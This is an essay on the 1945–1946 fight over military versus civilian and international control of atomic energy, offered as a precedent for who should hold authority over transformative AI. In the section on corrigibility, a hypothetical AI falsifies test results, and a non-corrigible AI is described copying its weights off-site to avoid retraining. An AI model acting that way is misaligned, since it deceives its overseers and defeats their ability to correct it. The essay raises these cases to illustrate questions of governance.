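# Civilian and International Control of Atomic Energy, 1945–1946, as a Precedent for Authority over AI

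## The decisions of 1945–1946 and why they are cited for AI

In August 1945 the United States became the first country to use atomic bombs, and for the next seventeen months its leaders argued over who should control atomic energy. The term covered bombs, power stations and the materials common to both. Congress had to decide whether to leave the programme with the Army, which had built it in wartime secrecy, or move it to civilian control, meaning officials outside the armed forces who answer to the President and Congress. The American government also had to decide whether any single country, including the United States, should hold the technology at all.

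On the day the first bomb fell, President Truman (1945) said in *White House Press Release on Hiroshima* that he would ask Congress for a commission to control atomic power within the United States, and would consider further how atomic power might help keep the peace. The United States would keep its production methods secret for the time being. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had already raised the problem of control with Truman less than two weeks after he took office in April, while the bomb was still unfinished. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) expected that the weapon would be very difficult to control both within a country and between countries, and thought this would require rights of inspection and internal controls beyond anything governments had yet considered.

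Congress and Truman settled domestic control of atomic energy by law in the summer of 1946, but the United Nations never reached agreement on international control. People who write about the control of AI often cite this period, and more of them cite the international failure than the domestic success.

### Why control of the material meant control of the bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If enough of the right material is close together, those neutrons split more nuclei in a growing chain reaction that ends in about a millionth of a second. A reactor runs the same chain reaction at a steady rate.

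More than 99 per cent of mined uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with the same chemistry and a different weight) that can. Chemical methods cannot separate the two, so engineers have to exploit a difference in mass of about one per cent, over and over, in enormous plants. Bomb material can also be made in a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can extract. Officials in the 1940s used the term "fissionable material" for uranium-235 and plutonium.

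A bomb needs kilograms of fissile material. In *The Franck Report*, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory expected that within ten years a bomb containing perhaps 20 kg of this material could match 20,000 tons of TNT, even though only 6 per cent of it would react (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The first stage of production had taken about three years of wartime effort and large, expensive construction.

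The proposals for control all start from the fact that a physicist could carry the theory across a border in his head but could not carry a separation plant. By 1945, physicists in several countries already knew most of the theory.

In the United States, the Army's Manhattan Project owned the separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Companies and universities ran much of the work under contract, but none of them had a bomb programme of its own. According to a wartime report in the National Security Archive, a Military Policy Committee had general charge of developing and making the bomb and planning its use from September 1942, and Brigadier General Leslie Groves had executive charge of the work. The science administrator Vannevar Bush sat on the committee with senior officers. So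 when Congress considered who should control atomic energy at home, a single government organisation already owned and directed the whole programme.

The people who knew most about this bottleneck did not expect it to last. Stimson told Truman that cheaper methods would probably let smaller nations, or even groups, build the bomb. Franck and colleagues expected reactors that converted common uranium and thorium to give the United States a substantial stockpile in another five or six years.

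### Warnings before Hiroshima

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and then learned in England of the bomb project. In a memorandum of July 1944, a year before the first bomb test, he argued to Roosevelt for international control. Bohr (1950) later published long extracts in *Open Letter to the United Nations*. He argued that a lasting danger to everyone could outweigh any temporary American advantage, and that the United States should approach the other allies while they were still fighting on the same side. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he explained why this was urgent. An offer made after rival preparations were well advanced might look like coercion, and no great nation would give in to that. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who study the episode for its lessons about later technologies in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that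 the 1944 memorandum gave no specifics on how control would operate, including what would happen to existing plants and weapons.

Roosevelt gave Bohr a long hearing in August 1944. The next month he and Winston Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the work in order to seek an agreement on its control, and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*; "tube alloys" was the British code name for the project).

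Bush and James Conant, the chemist who helped him run wartime research, sent Stimson a memorandum on 30 September 1944. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, cites two historians who trace the memorandum to their alarm at Roosevelt's belief that Britain and America could keep a monopoly after the war. Bush and Conant thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation with access to atomic laboratories, factories and military facilities worldwide. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, neither Bush nor Stimson passed the proposal on to Roosevelt.

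The Franck Report of 11 June 1945 is best known for opposing a surprise attack on Japan and asking for a demonstration on a desert or a barren island. Its reasoning was largely about control, since a country that had built such a weapon in secret and released it without warning would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. The report also sketched two ways to police an agreement. An international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could make explosives, though this would also rule out atomic power stations. Or the board could permit production and account exactly for every pound of uranium, which would take more trust. The report called for real inspection in either case, because no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures.

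Others in the government saw the situation differently. According to the Department of Energy history, Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, argued for all-out production and for using the monopoly to make the Soviet government more manageable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. The scientists' forecast was much more accurate. The difference mattered because a country that expects to keep its monopoly for twenty years has much less reason to bargain than one that expects to lose it in four.

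Stimson's own views changed. In July 1945 he doubted that America could safely share atomic secrets with a police state under any system of control. By 11 September, according to his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he still wanted the Soviet state to change, but he no longer thought America could use the bomb to bring that about.

### From the first test to the handover

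The domestic and the international decisions ran side by side, sometimes in the same week.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | The Manhattan Project tests the first atomic bomb in New Mexico. |
| 24 July 1945 | At the Potsdam Conference Truman tells Joseph Stalin that the United States has a new weapon of unusual force. Stalin already knows of the bomb from his spies. |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan announces its surrender on 15 August. |
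| 3 October 1945 | Truman sends Congress a message on atomic energy. The May–Johnson bill for domestic control, which the military backs, enters Congress the same day. |
| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada issue a joint declaration in favour of international action. |
| 20 December 1945 | Senator Brien McMahon introduces a rival domestic bill, presenting it as the civilian alternative. |
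| Late December 1945 | At a conference in Moscow, Stalin agrees to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. |
| 24 January 1946 | The UN General Assembly creates the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), a negotiating body. |
| March 1946 | A State Department committee completes the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a plan for international ownership. |
| 14 and 19 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to UNAEC, and Andrei Gromyko answers with the Soviet one. |
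| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which creates a civilian body, the United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). |
| Late December 1946 | Ten members of UNAEC vote for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstain, which amounts to a veto. |
| 1 January 1947 | The AEC takes over the Manhattan Project's plants, laboratories and bombs. |

Neither government paused its own atomic programme during the negotiations, and the United States sought international control while trying to keep its lead. In his October message, Truman said the hope of civilisation lay in international arrangements that would lead, if possible, to giving up the bomb (Truman Library, 1945). Six weeks later, he and the British and Canadian prime ministers conceded in a declaration that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons (Truman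 Library, 1945). In July 1948, Truman said he had tried to put the dangerous side of atomic energy beyond the reach of any one nation, and had meanwhile ordered every effort to keep the American lead (Truman Library, 1948).

### The question for AI

Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change the economy, or the balance of power between states, as much as the most important past technologies did. If it is built, someone will hold authority over it, which here means the final right to decide whether to train, deploy, correct or shut down a system.

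In 1945 the serious candidates to control atomic energy were a national government and an international body, because a government had built the bomb. With AI, the developer is also a candidate. One of the main differences Zaidi and Dafoe identify between the cases is that states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies do most of the work on AI.

Another difference is that an AI system takes instructions and a bomb does not. This changes the question of authority, because the system's designers have to decide whose instructions it will accept. A system's principal is the person or body whose instructions and corrections its designers build it to accept. A system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown from its principal without resisting or working around them.

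A company might use an AI system in its own data centre to design computer chips. If the engineers discover that the system has been reporting false test results, they may order it to stop so that they can retrain it. A corrigible system stops. It also does nothing beforehand to frustrate the retraining, such as copying its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a machine the engineers don't control. But if a defence ministry that depends on the chips orders the system to carry on, corrigibility doesn't determine which order the system should follow. The outcome then depends on which body the designers made the principal, meaning the one whose orders the system follows, or, if they chose none, on who can cut the power.

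The question that runs from 1945 to the present is whether the first transformative AI systems should accept a developer, a state or an international body as their principal, when any of the three could hold final authority over them.

Zaidi and Dafoe treat the period as a single observation, in which one large shock could have produced a different ending, so they put more weight on how officials formed their beliefs than on how the negotiations came out. They think the period is worth studying because influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving up its monopoly. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that many of the uses don't require the two technologies to be much alike. A failed plan can serve as a warning even to people who think AI barely resembles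 uranium, whereas copying an institution requires a much closer resemblance.

Today's proposals differ on whether outsiders could inspect AI and control its inputs, especially the advanced chips that several writers in Hatz's review treat as the counterpart of fissionable material. They also differ on whether a country in the lead would share authority. Supporters of state authority want a national government to take charge of the most capable systems, much as the American government did with the bomb. Supporters of multinational authority want several countries to hold such systems jointly, and some use the Acheson–Lilienthal plan as their model. Supporters of narrower agreements doubt that either transfer of authority would work or be wise. They want governments to agree on limited matters, such as safety rules and access to chips, and to leave the systems with the companies that build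 them.

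## The dispute over military or civilian control in the United States

Putting a technology under government control does not settle which officials will run it. Both main bills before Congress in 1945 put atomic energy under a federal commission, so lawmakers spent most of the next ten months arguing about who would sit on the commission, how much it could keep secret and what part the Army would play.

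### The War Department's bill

Bush, Conant and their colleague Irvin Stewart sketched a domestic law in July 1944. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy, asked for a proper draft. Two War Department lawyers, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, wrote it. They modelled the new organisation on the Manhattan Project, and their first version gave military members four of the nine seats on the commission.

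Royall and Marbury wanted experts to run atomic energy with as little political interference as possible. The commissioners would serve part-time for indefinite terms, and the President would have only limited power to remove them. An administrator and a deputy would do the daily work, and the bill expressly allowed members of the armed forces to hold both posts. The commission could take over property, operate plants, conduct research, regulate every use of atomic energy and write its own security rules. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives the penalty for breaking those rules as a fine of up to $100,000 or up to five years in prison, while other histories give a maximum prison term of ten years.

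Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill on 3 October 1945, and it became known as the May–Johnson bill.

Its supporters had good reasons to hurry. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016), employment at the Manhattan Project's sites fell steeply after the war, and many officials expected the hastily built plants to close. Groves was keeping the programme going under wartime authority. A commission organised like the wartime programme could take over quickly and keep the people who knew how to run the plants.

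Truman pressed Congress to pass the bill quickly. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves, Bush and Conant testified in the House that the commission needed its sweeping powers because only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Bush also told the committee that in a nationalistic world every country would try to catch up in anything so powerful, and that the United States had to stay strong. Isaiah Bowman of Johns Hopkins University thought that only the military phase of the war had ended.

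Bush and Conant, both civilians, supported the bill because they wanted a strong domestic authority in place while no international one existed. It would be unfair to read their support as a preference for secrecy or Army rule, since a year earlier they had proposed a free international exchange of scientific information.

There was also a serious argument for a part-time commission. Groves, when he later opposed the rival bill, argued that part-time posts would attract more eminent people. The head of a university or a large company might give the government a few days a month but would be unlikely to resign for a salaried job in Washington. But part-time commissioners depend on whoever is in the office every day, and the May–Johnson bill allowed that person to be a general.

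Several of the project's most famous physicists accepted the bill, including Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had some misgivings, and TIME's *Terribly More Terrible* described his support as half-hearted. He accepted that some secrecy was necessary, but he told Congress that total control should not be the "pattern for the future" and called the gossip of scientists "the lifeblood of physics".

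### The scientists' movement

Most of the opposition came from lower-ranking scientists on the project, especially at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and at Oak Ridge. They were still under wartime secrecy rules when the opposition began. The Manhattan District, the Army office that ran the bomb project, wrote to the Chicago physicist Leo Szilard that Japan's surrender did not in any way change the limits on what information he could release.

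The Army had also unintentionally helped the scientists organise. As the American Physical Society points out, gathering them in a few large laboratories had put them in closer touch than ever before. When the May–Johnson bill appeared, scientists at the different sites were already in contact, and those in Chicago began sending telegrams to Los Alamos.

The scientists feared first that the bill would hinder their own work. Physicists make progress by telling one another what they have tried, and under the bill a researcher could go to prison for doing so without permission. Fermi accepted the bill but warned that the United States would lose its scientific lead unless research was free of control. Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor whom the scientists had enlisted, objected that the bill would amount to a judgement on how best to carry out research. Scientists at Oak Ridge felt that the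 free exchange of information should resume now that the war was over, according to a history from Y-12, one of the wartime uranium plants there.

The scientists' argument about accountability was better still, because it would have applied even to an all-civilian commission. In a petition that Szilard gave to the House committee, the Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists complained that neither the commission nor the administrator would answer to the President or anyone else for how they made and enforced policy. The commission would also write the security rules, and could use them to hide decisions that outsiders might want to criticise. If the administrator shut down a promising line of research by mistake, the physicists best able to explain the mistake would be breaking the law if they did so in public.

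According to a Washington report of 19 October in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, Harold Urey, a chemist who had worked on separating uranium, said in a statement approved by four colleagues that the bill would create a "potential dictator". According to the same report, critics thought the bill was so nationalistic that other countries would be justified in treating the United States with suspicion and fear. The State Department had raised a related objection when the draft circulated in August, since it was still trying to work out an international agreement.

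May's handling of the hearings greatly helped his opponents. He allowed one day, 9 October, and heard from witnesses close to the War Department. Szilard, Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum. After Szilard and others lobbied members of Congress in Washington, May agreed to a second day, 18 October. Szilard and the Chicago physicist Herbert Anderson testified that day that the bill was so strict it would keep young scientists out of the field.

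According to TIME's *The Atomic Age*, the protests also affected the House committee, which began to overhaul the bill after scientists flooded it with complaints. Some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown.

In November the scientists from the different sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small Washington office and one secretary. It could hardly have won by itself, but the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large union federation, also supported civilian control. Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas, a California Democrat, argued that Americans needed to know more before their representatives acted. The parties had no set position on atomic energy and few members of Congress understood it, so people who could explain it had unusual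 influence.

Meanwhile, Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, had held up the bill in the Senate because he wanted a special committee of both houses to handle atomic energy. He did not get one, but Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, persuaded the Senate to set up its own special committee, which he chaired.

Truman then withdrew his support from the May–Johnson bill. John Snyder, who ran the agency in charge of converting the economy to peacetime, had given him a list of the bill's defects, including its neglect of research into peaceful uses of atomic energy. By the end of 1945, the War Department had lost the President's support for its bill and control of the Senate's timetable.

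### McMahon's bill and its concessions

McMahon's committee spent much of November and December learning physics, with Condon as its adviser. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, S. 1717. It proposed five full-time commissioners in place of the nine part-time ones, made no exemption for serving officers and restricted scientific research much less. The commission would also control the production and storage of weapons.

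McMahon presented the choice as one between military and civilian control. This was politically effective but slightly exaggerated, since the May–Johnson bill also provided for a civilian commission. McMahon's bill differed mainly in how easily officers could come to dominate the commission. Americans greatly admired the armed forces in 1945, but they also had a long tradition of distrusting standing armies. McMahon appealed to that distrust without asking anyone to admire the armed forces less.

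Groves opposed the new bill. According to Atomic Archive, he thought it had weak security provisions and too little military presence, disliked the full-time commissioners, and objected to leaving weapons in civilian hands. The last objection was reasonable from a soldier's point of view, because if war came suddenly, the armed forces would have to ask another agency for the bombs they were supposed to use.

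Supporters of civilian control kept their commission but made concessions, first on secrecy and then on the military's access to the commission's business. On 16 February 1946, with the bill still before the Senate committee, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected, and Canadian authorities arrested 22 people. Members of Congress feared that Soviet spies were systematically stealing atomic secrets. McMahon called a closed session with Groves, Secretary of State Byrnes and J. Edgar Hoover, director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had given Soviet agents information about the bomb project.

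Nunn May spied under the wartime secrecy rules, before any civilian commission existed, so his case was poor evidence that civilians would guard secrets worse than soldiers. It still badly damaged the scientists' hopes of open research, because after February any senator who defended the free exchange of information had to explain why it would not help future spies.

Conservative members then rewrote the bill's section on information. They changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and added the category of Restricted Data, which covers atomic information that is secret from its creation unless the government releases it. The bill the scientists supported now restricted access to research, something they had attacked the May–Johnson bill for doing.

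The second concession gave the armed forces a formal advisory role. Groves persuaded Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board, which became the Military Liaison Committee, with members from the War and Navy Departments. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the committee would learn of the commission's decisions and could make recommendations, but it had no final authority. This gave the military much less power than it would have had if it could appoint an administrator from its own ranks.

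The revised bill also let the President order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. This partly addressed Groves's worry about custody, meaning physical possession of the bombs, while leaving the decision with an elected official. From the Eisenhower administration onward, the military held nearly every American nuclear weapon but still needed the President's authority to use one, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

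Other changes helped the civilians. The senators gave commissioners fixed, staggered five-year terms and created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both houses, to oversee the commission. This answered much of the scientists' complaint that nobody could hold the commission to account. The committee's members could ask about work the commission kept from the public.

The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June 1946. The bill had a harder time in the House, where the Military Affairs Committee, which May still chaired, held another round of hearings from 11 to 26 June. May reported the bill to the full House on 10 July with minority views attached (May, 1946, *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946*).

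Douglas, who sponsored the bill in the House, had to defend its much-reduced provisions for releasing information against the charge that they would give away the secret of the bomb. She replied that America's lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that the bill could preserve its lead in research. The project's scientists had been making the same forecast since 1944. Even so, on 19 July the House voted 99 to 94 to remove a Senate provision for sharing information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations. According to the Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946), Charles Elston, an Ohio Republican, argued that the clause amounted to promising industrial secrets to foreigners in advance. The final Act shut out other countries, including Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb.

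The House also put one military representative on the commission. The next day it passed the amended bill by 265 votes to 79.

Some of the fiercest resistance was over patents and had little to do with the Army. In *Patents and Atomic Energy*, Newman and Miller described a conflict between national security and private property, and thought the patent clauses provoked the most bitter debate. The Senate wanted tight limits on private patents in the field, and many House members disliked them. When negotiators from the two chambers met to reconcile their bills, Senator Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican, spoke for ninety minutes in favour of the Senate's version. According to the lawyer Byron Miller, quoted in Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a polemic against the resulting government monopoly, Millikin had concluded that only the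 Senate's clause would both keep the secrets and serve the public in a field that taxpayers had paid to develop.

The Senate's negotiators won most of these arguments. TIME reported that Vandenberg led them in insisting on a commission without military officers, and that the House backed down. Both chambers approved the compromise on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

### What decided the outcome

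Miller (1948), in *A Law Is Passed*, gave the scientists most of the credit, portraying them as young political unknowns, sure of their subject, who faced a fearful and uncertain Congress and became a major force in writing the law. Miller had taken part himself. He had worked in Snyder's agency, which had advised Truman against the May–Johnson bill, and AIP's *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946* include drafts of the legislation. His involvement doesn't make his verdict wrong, but it does show that the scientists had allies inside the government as well as a public campaign. The main official account, Hewlett and Anderson's (1962) *The New World, 1939-1946*, also needs some care. It is the AEC's own history, written with access to classified files, and Hewlett admitted that AEC officials could have the text changed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Hewlett and Anderson 1962*.

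The order of events supports Miller on the first half of the story. In early October 1945 the May–Johnson bill had the support of the President, the War Department, the best-known scientific administrators and a friendly House committee. By the end of the year it had failed. The scientists' organisation explains that, with help from Vandenberg, whose delay in the Senate gave them time to be heard. No spy case or change in the international situation does. If the Senate had moved as fast as May wanted, the telegrams and petitions might have arrived after the vote.

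The scientists' organisation explains the second half of the dispute less well. They were still campaigning in the spring of 1946, yet they made concessions on secrecy, one of their main reasons for fighting. The bill passed because of a compromise, in which a military liaison committee and stricter information rules gave cautious members of Congress a reason to accept civilian commissioners. Vandenberg's record shows how this compromise worked. He delayed the War Department's bill, sponsored the liaison committee, and then refused to let the House put an officer on the commission. The final law was very close to what he was willing to support.

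Argument swayed Congress mostly when the choice was simple. Members could choose between civilian and military control without knowing any physics, and the advocates of civilian control won almost completely. How much secrecy atomic research required was a technical question. The scientists probably had the better case, but a frightened Congress decided against them. The National WWII Museum concludes that the scientists succeeded in their broader mission and that Congress relaxed the limits on sharing knowledge. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Restricted Data category, which kept a whole subject secret by default.

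Some of the campaigners were disappointed within two years. In the spring of 1948, Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois who had worked for the McMahon bill, wrote an angry letter to David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the next volume of the official history, he complained that the commission was reluctant to do anything that ultraconservatives in Congress or the armed forces might find "unpalatable". Although every commissioner was a civilian by then, Ridenour thought they were deferring to the people he had campaigned against.

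## What the Atomic Energy Act gave the civilian commission

The Atomic Energy Act explains some of the commissioners' caution, which Ridenour criticized as timidity. It made the AEC the owner of almost everything atomic in the United States. It also gave the President, Congress and the armed forces several ways to pressure the commission, which had little power to resist.

### The commission and its overseers

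Section 2 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up the five-member commission. The President appointed the members with the Senate's consent, but could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On paper, he could not dismiss a commissioner for disagreeing with him. The first five had less protection than their successors because all their terms ended in August 1948, and staggered five-year terms began only after that.

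The head of the Division of Military Application, which dealt with weapons, had to be an officer of the armed forces, but the commissioners chose him. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the service secretaries at first proposed only General Kenneth Nichols, Groves's wartime deputy. The commissioners wanted a clean break with the Manhattan Project, so they asked for more names and picked a young colonel, James McCormack.

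Three committees watched or advised the commission. The General Advisory Committee's nine civilian members, appointed by the President, advised on scientific and technical matters. The commission could ignore their advice but at first rarely did, because only one commissioner, Robert Bacher, knew the technology well, and the committee included Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant. Hewlett and Duncan describe the committee's opinions in March 1947 as almost overriding.

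The Military Liaison Committee had stronger rights than its name suggests. The commission had to consult it on anything the committee thought relevant to military uses. The committee could not overrule the commission, but it could object in writing and then take the dispute to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, who could take it to the President for a final decision. For example, it could do this if the commissioners wanted to give plutonium to medical researchers and the officers thought the bomb makers needed it.

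The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber belonging to the same party. It could subpoena witnesses and documents, and it received every bill mainly about atomic energy. The AEC had a legal duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", whereas most committees of Congress have to find out what an agency is doing before they can object.

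### What the commission owned and what it could license

Section 5 made all fissionable material in the country the commission's property, including any produced later. A university could hold a little plutonium for an experiment but could not own it, and the commission could not give any applicant enough for a weapon. Section 4 made the commission the only lawful owner of production plants, except for research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time. Companies could still run the plants under contract, as they had for the Army, if they submitted to frequent inspection.

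Private owners could keep uranium still in the ground, but once they had mined it, they needed a licence to sell, ship or export it, unless the quantity was trivial.

Section 7 allowed the commission to license commercial uses of atomic energy, but its conditions made a private atomic power industry almost impossible. Before issuing a licence, the commission had to report on the likely social, economic and international effects of the proposed use, and then wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. No commercial licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material. An ordinary uranium reactor inevitably makes some plutonium, so a company could not own a normal atomic power station even if the commission and Congress both approved.

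Section 11 contained the patent rules that had divided the two chambers. It abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, compensated their owners, and required inventors to report such inventions within sixty days. For peaceful uses, the commission could make a patent available to its licensees at a reasonable royalty. An engineer could patent an important part for a power reactor, for example, but could not use the patent to shut out licensed competitors.

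The commission could do weapons research on its own authority, but under section 6 it could build bombs only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The President also set how much fissionable material was produced each year. He could order the commission to deliver bombs to the armed forces, or authorise the armed forces to make their own.

The Act did not specify who could order an atomic attack. People often cite it as the legal basis for the President's power to order one, but "The President and the Bomb" points out that it covers only the manufacture and possession of weapons.

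| Power | Who held it in 1947 | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Own fissionable material | The commission | Others could hold small amounts with its permission. |
| Own production plants | The commission | Small research facilities could stay in other hands. |
| Build bombs | The commission | The President had to consent every year, and could let the armed forces build them too. |
| Hold bombs | The commission | The President could order delivery to the armed forces at any time. |
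| Order use | The President, by practice | The Act was silent. |
| Inspect | The commission, over contractors, licensees and researchers | The Joint Committee could demand papers and testimony from the commission. |
| Veto | The President, in disputes between the commission and the armed forces | The Senate could reject nominees, and Congress could pass a law to stop a commercial licence. |

### Restricted Data and the treaty clause

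Section 10 defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the commission decided it could safely publish. The definition was not limited to government work, so a bomb design that a physicist worked out alone at home would be Restricted Data from the moment he finished it. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret".

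Anyone who passed on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help another country could go to prison for up to ten years. If the offender intended either result, the maximum was twenty years. The court could impose life imprisonment or death if the offender intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended that sentence. The death penalty was harsher than the prison terms that the scientists had objected to in the May–Johnson bill.

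The same section directed the commission to encourage the free exchange of scientific ideas, but the penalties all discouraged it. An official broke no law by holding back a harmless paper but might end his career by releasing a harmful one, so a cautious official would usually choose secrecy.

Section 8 connected the Act to the United Nations talks, which had begun less than two months before Truman signed it. If the Senate approved a treaty, or Congress approved another kind of international agreement, any conflicting part of the Act would lose its force. Congress could therefore have moved American plants to an international authority without first repealing the commission's monopoly, but no such agreement came into force.

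### The handover and the missing bombs

When the AEC took over on 1 January 1947, it inherited an enterprise in poor condition. Hewlett and Duncan describe Los Alamos as a shell of the wartime laboratory, with dilapidated buildings and most of its famous scientists gone. The reactors at Hanford were in a precarious state, and the process for extracting plutonium from their fuel wasted much of the uranium.

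On 2 February the General Advisory Committee met to discuss priorities. Members closed their notebooks while Bacher told them the number of bombs, which until a few weeks earlier only Groves and a handful of his staff had known. Oppenheimer wanted to give power reactors a high priority because they could lead the public to see atomic energy as a promise rather than a threat. Fermi had similar hopes, but thought that weapons had to come first because of the international situation. Nearly all the members came to agree with him. Within five weeks of the handover, an all-civilian committee had put bombs ahead of the peaceful research that many supporters of civilian control had hoped for.

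The commissioners briefed Truman on 3 April. Their report left the number of available bombs blank, and Lilienthal gave the figure aloud. The stockpile probably contained parts for about seven bombs. None was ready for use, the civilian teams that had assembled earlier bombs had broken up, and the Army had not finished training replacements. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Truman was visibly shocked.

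The Act made the President responsible for setting the rate of bomb production, but Truman apparently learned how small the stockpile was only after civilians took it over. Under the Army, Groves had guarded the number so closely that it did not reach the man who most needed it. This is a strong point in favour of the transfer, although the AEC remained secretive too. When Truman approved the year's production plan two weeks later, he asked Lilienthal to keep the document in the commission's files because it was too sensitive even for the White House.

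During the meeting on 3 April, an aide brought news that the Senate had voted 52 to 38 against sending the commissioners' nominations back to committee. Senator Robert Taft and other Republicans had called Lilienthal too radical and too tolerant of communists. The Senate confirmed the commissioners on 9 April. For more than three months they had run the programme without knowing whether they would keep their jobs, and had put off several decisions as a result.

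### Who should hold the bombs

The armed forces did not accept that a civilian agency should keep their most powerful weapon. Early in 1948, after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, the military began a serious campaign for custody. In June the Soviet Union cut off the land routes to West Berlin, and on 21 July Secretary of Defense James Forrestal formally asked Truman for custody.

According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Forrestal argued that splitting control between two agencies could cause delay or confusion during a surprise attack, and that soldiers needed to handle a weapon regularly to use it well. He also argued that the armed forces could spread the bombs among bases where they would be ready once the President approved their use, and that military experience would help the designers improve later models.

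Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had answered some of this two months earlier. New tests had made almost every part of the existing bombs obsolete, so his laboratory would have to keep recalling them for changes. Inspecting stored bombs was also part of improving them, and he doubted that soldiers could master the inspections. Lilienthal added that the commission had tested its emergency procedures and could get a message from the President to the weapons base in New Mexico within thirty minutes.

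The thirty-minute figure answered the worry about delay well, but not the problem of moving bombs overseas. The technical argument for civilian custody was weaker, because most of the General Advisory Committee thought the armed forces could learn the work in time. The committee suggested handing over part of the stockpile to them. If skill had been the only reason for civilian custody, that reason would have disappeared once the Army had trained enough people.

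Lilienthal therefore argued from principle. According to his notes in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), he told Truman that the technical questions could wait, because the decision was about broad policy and belonged to the president as the nation's chief magistrate as well as its military commander. Truman agreed. When the Air Force Secretary compared the bomb to goods that salesmen take out on the road, Truman replied, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon."

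Lilienthal was not a neutral witness, and his notes make the military men look foolish. But in a shorter account of the same meeting, the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), Truman also insists on keeping responsibility for the bomb's use.

Truman refused the request two days later. On 24 July he announced that custody of atomic weapons was a proper function of the civil authorities, because a free society puts civil authority above military power (Truman Library, 1948). In September he tacitly approved a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, which left the decision to use atomic weapons to the President. According to Wellerstein, NSC-30 was the first official document to state that rule.

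Truman began to relax his refusal on custody two years later. After the Korean War began in June 1950, he let the armed forces move bombs without their nuclear cores to Britain, which meant that only the cores would have to cross the Atlantic in an emergency (Anders, Hall and colleagues, *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program*, 1983). In April 1951 he also released a small number of cores. By September 1952 the commission and the armed forces had agreed on a general rule. Under *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), the Department of Defense would hold all the bombs overseas and as many at home as it needed to be ready, and the commission would keep the rest.

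Under Eisenhower, the armed forces took over most of the stockpile. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961) gave President Kennedy's national security adviser a short history of the transfers. Belk concluded that the commission had stopped making any concerted effort to defend civilian control in 1956, when Eisenhower agreed that the entire stockpile should pass automatically to the armed forces in an emergency. By the 1960 and 1961 fiscal years, the commission held less than 10 per cent of the stockpile. Belk thought the commission still wanted custody and had chosen a "rather poor way of saying it".

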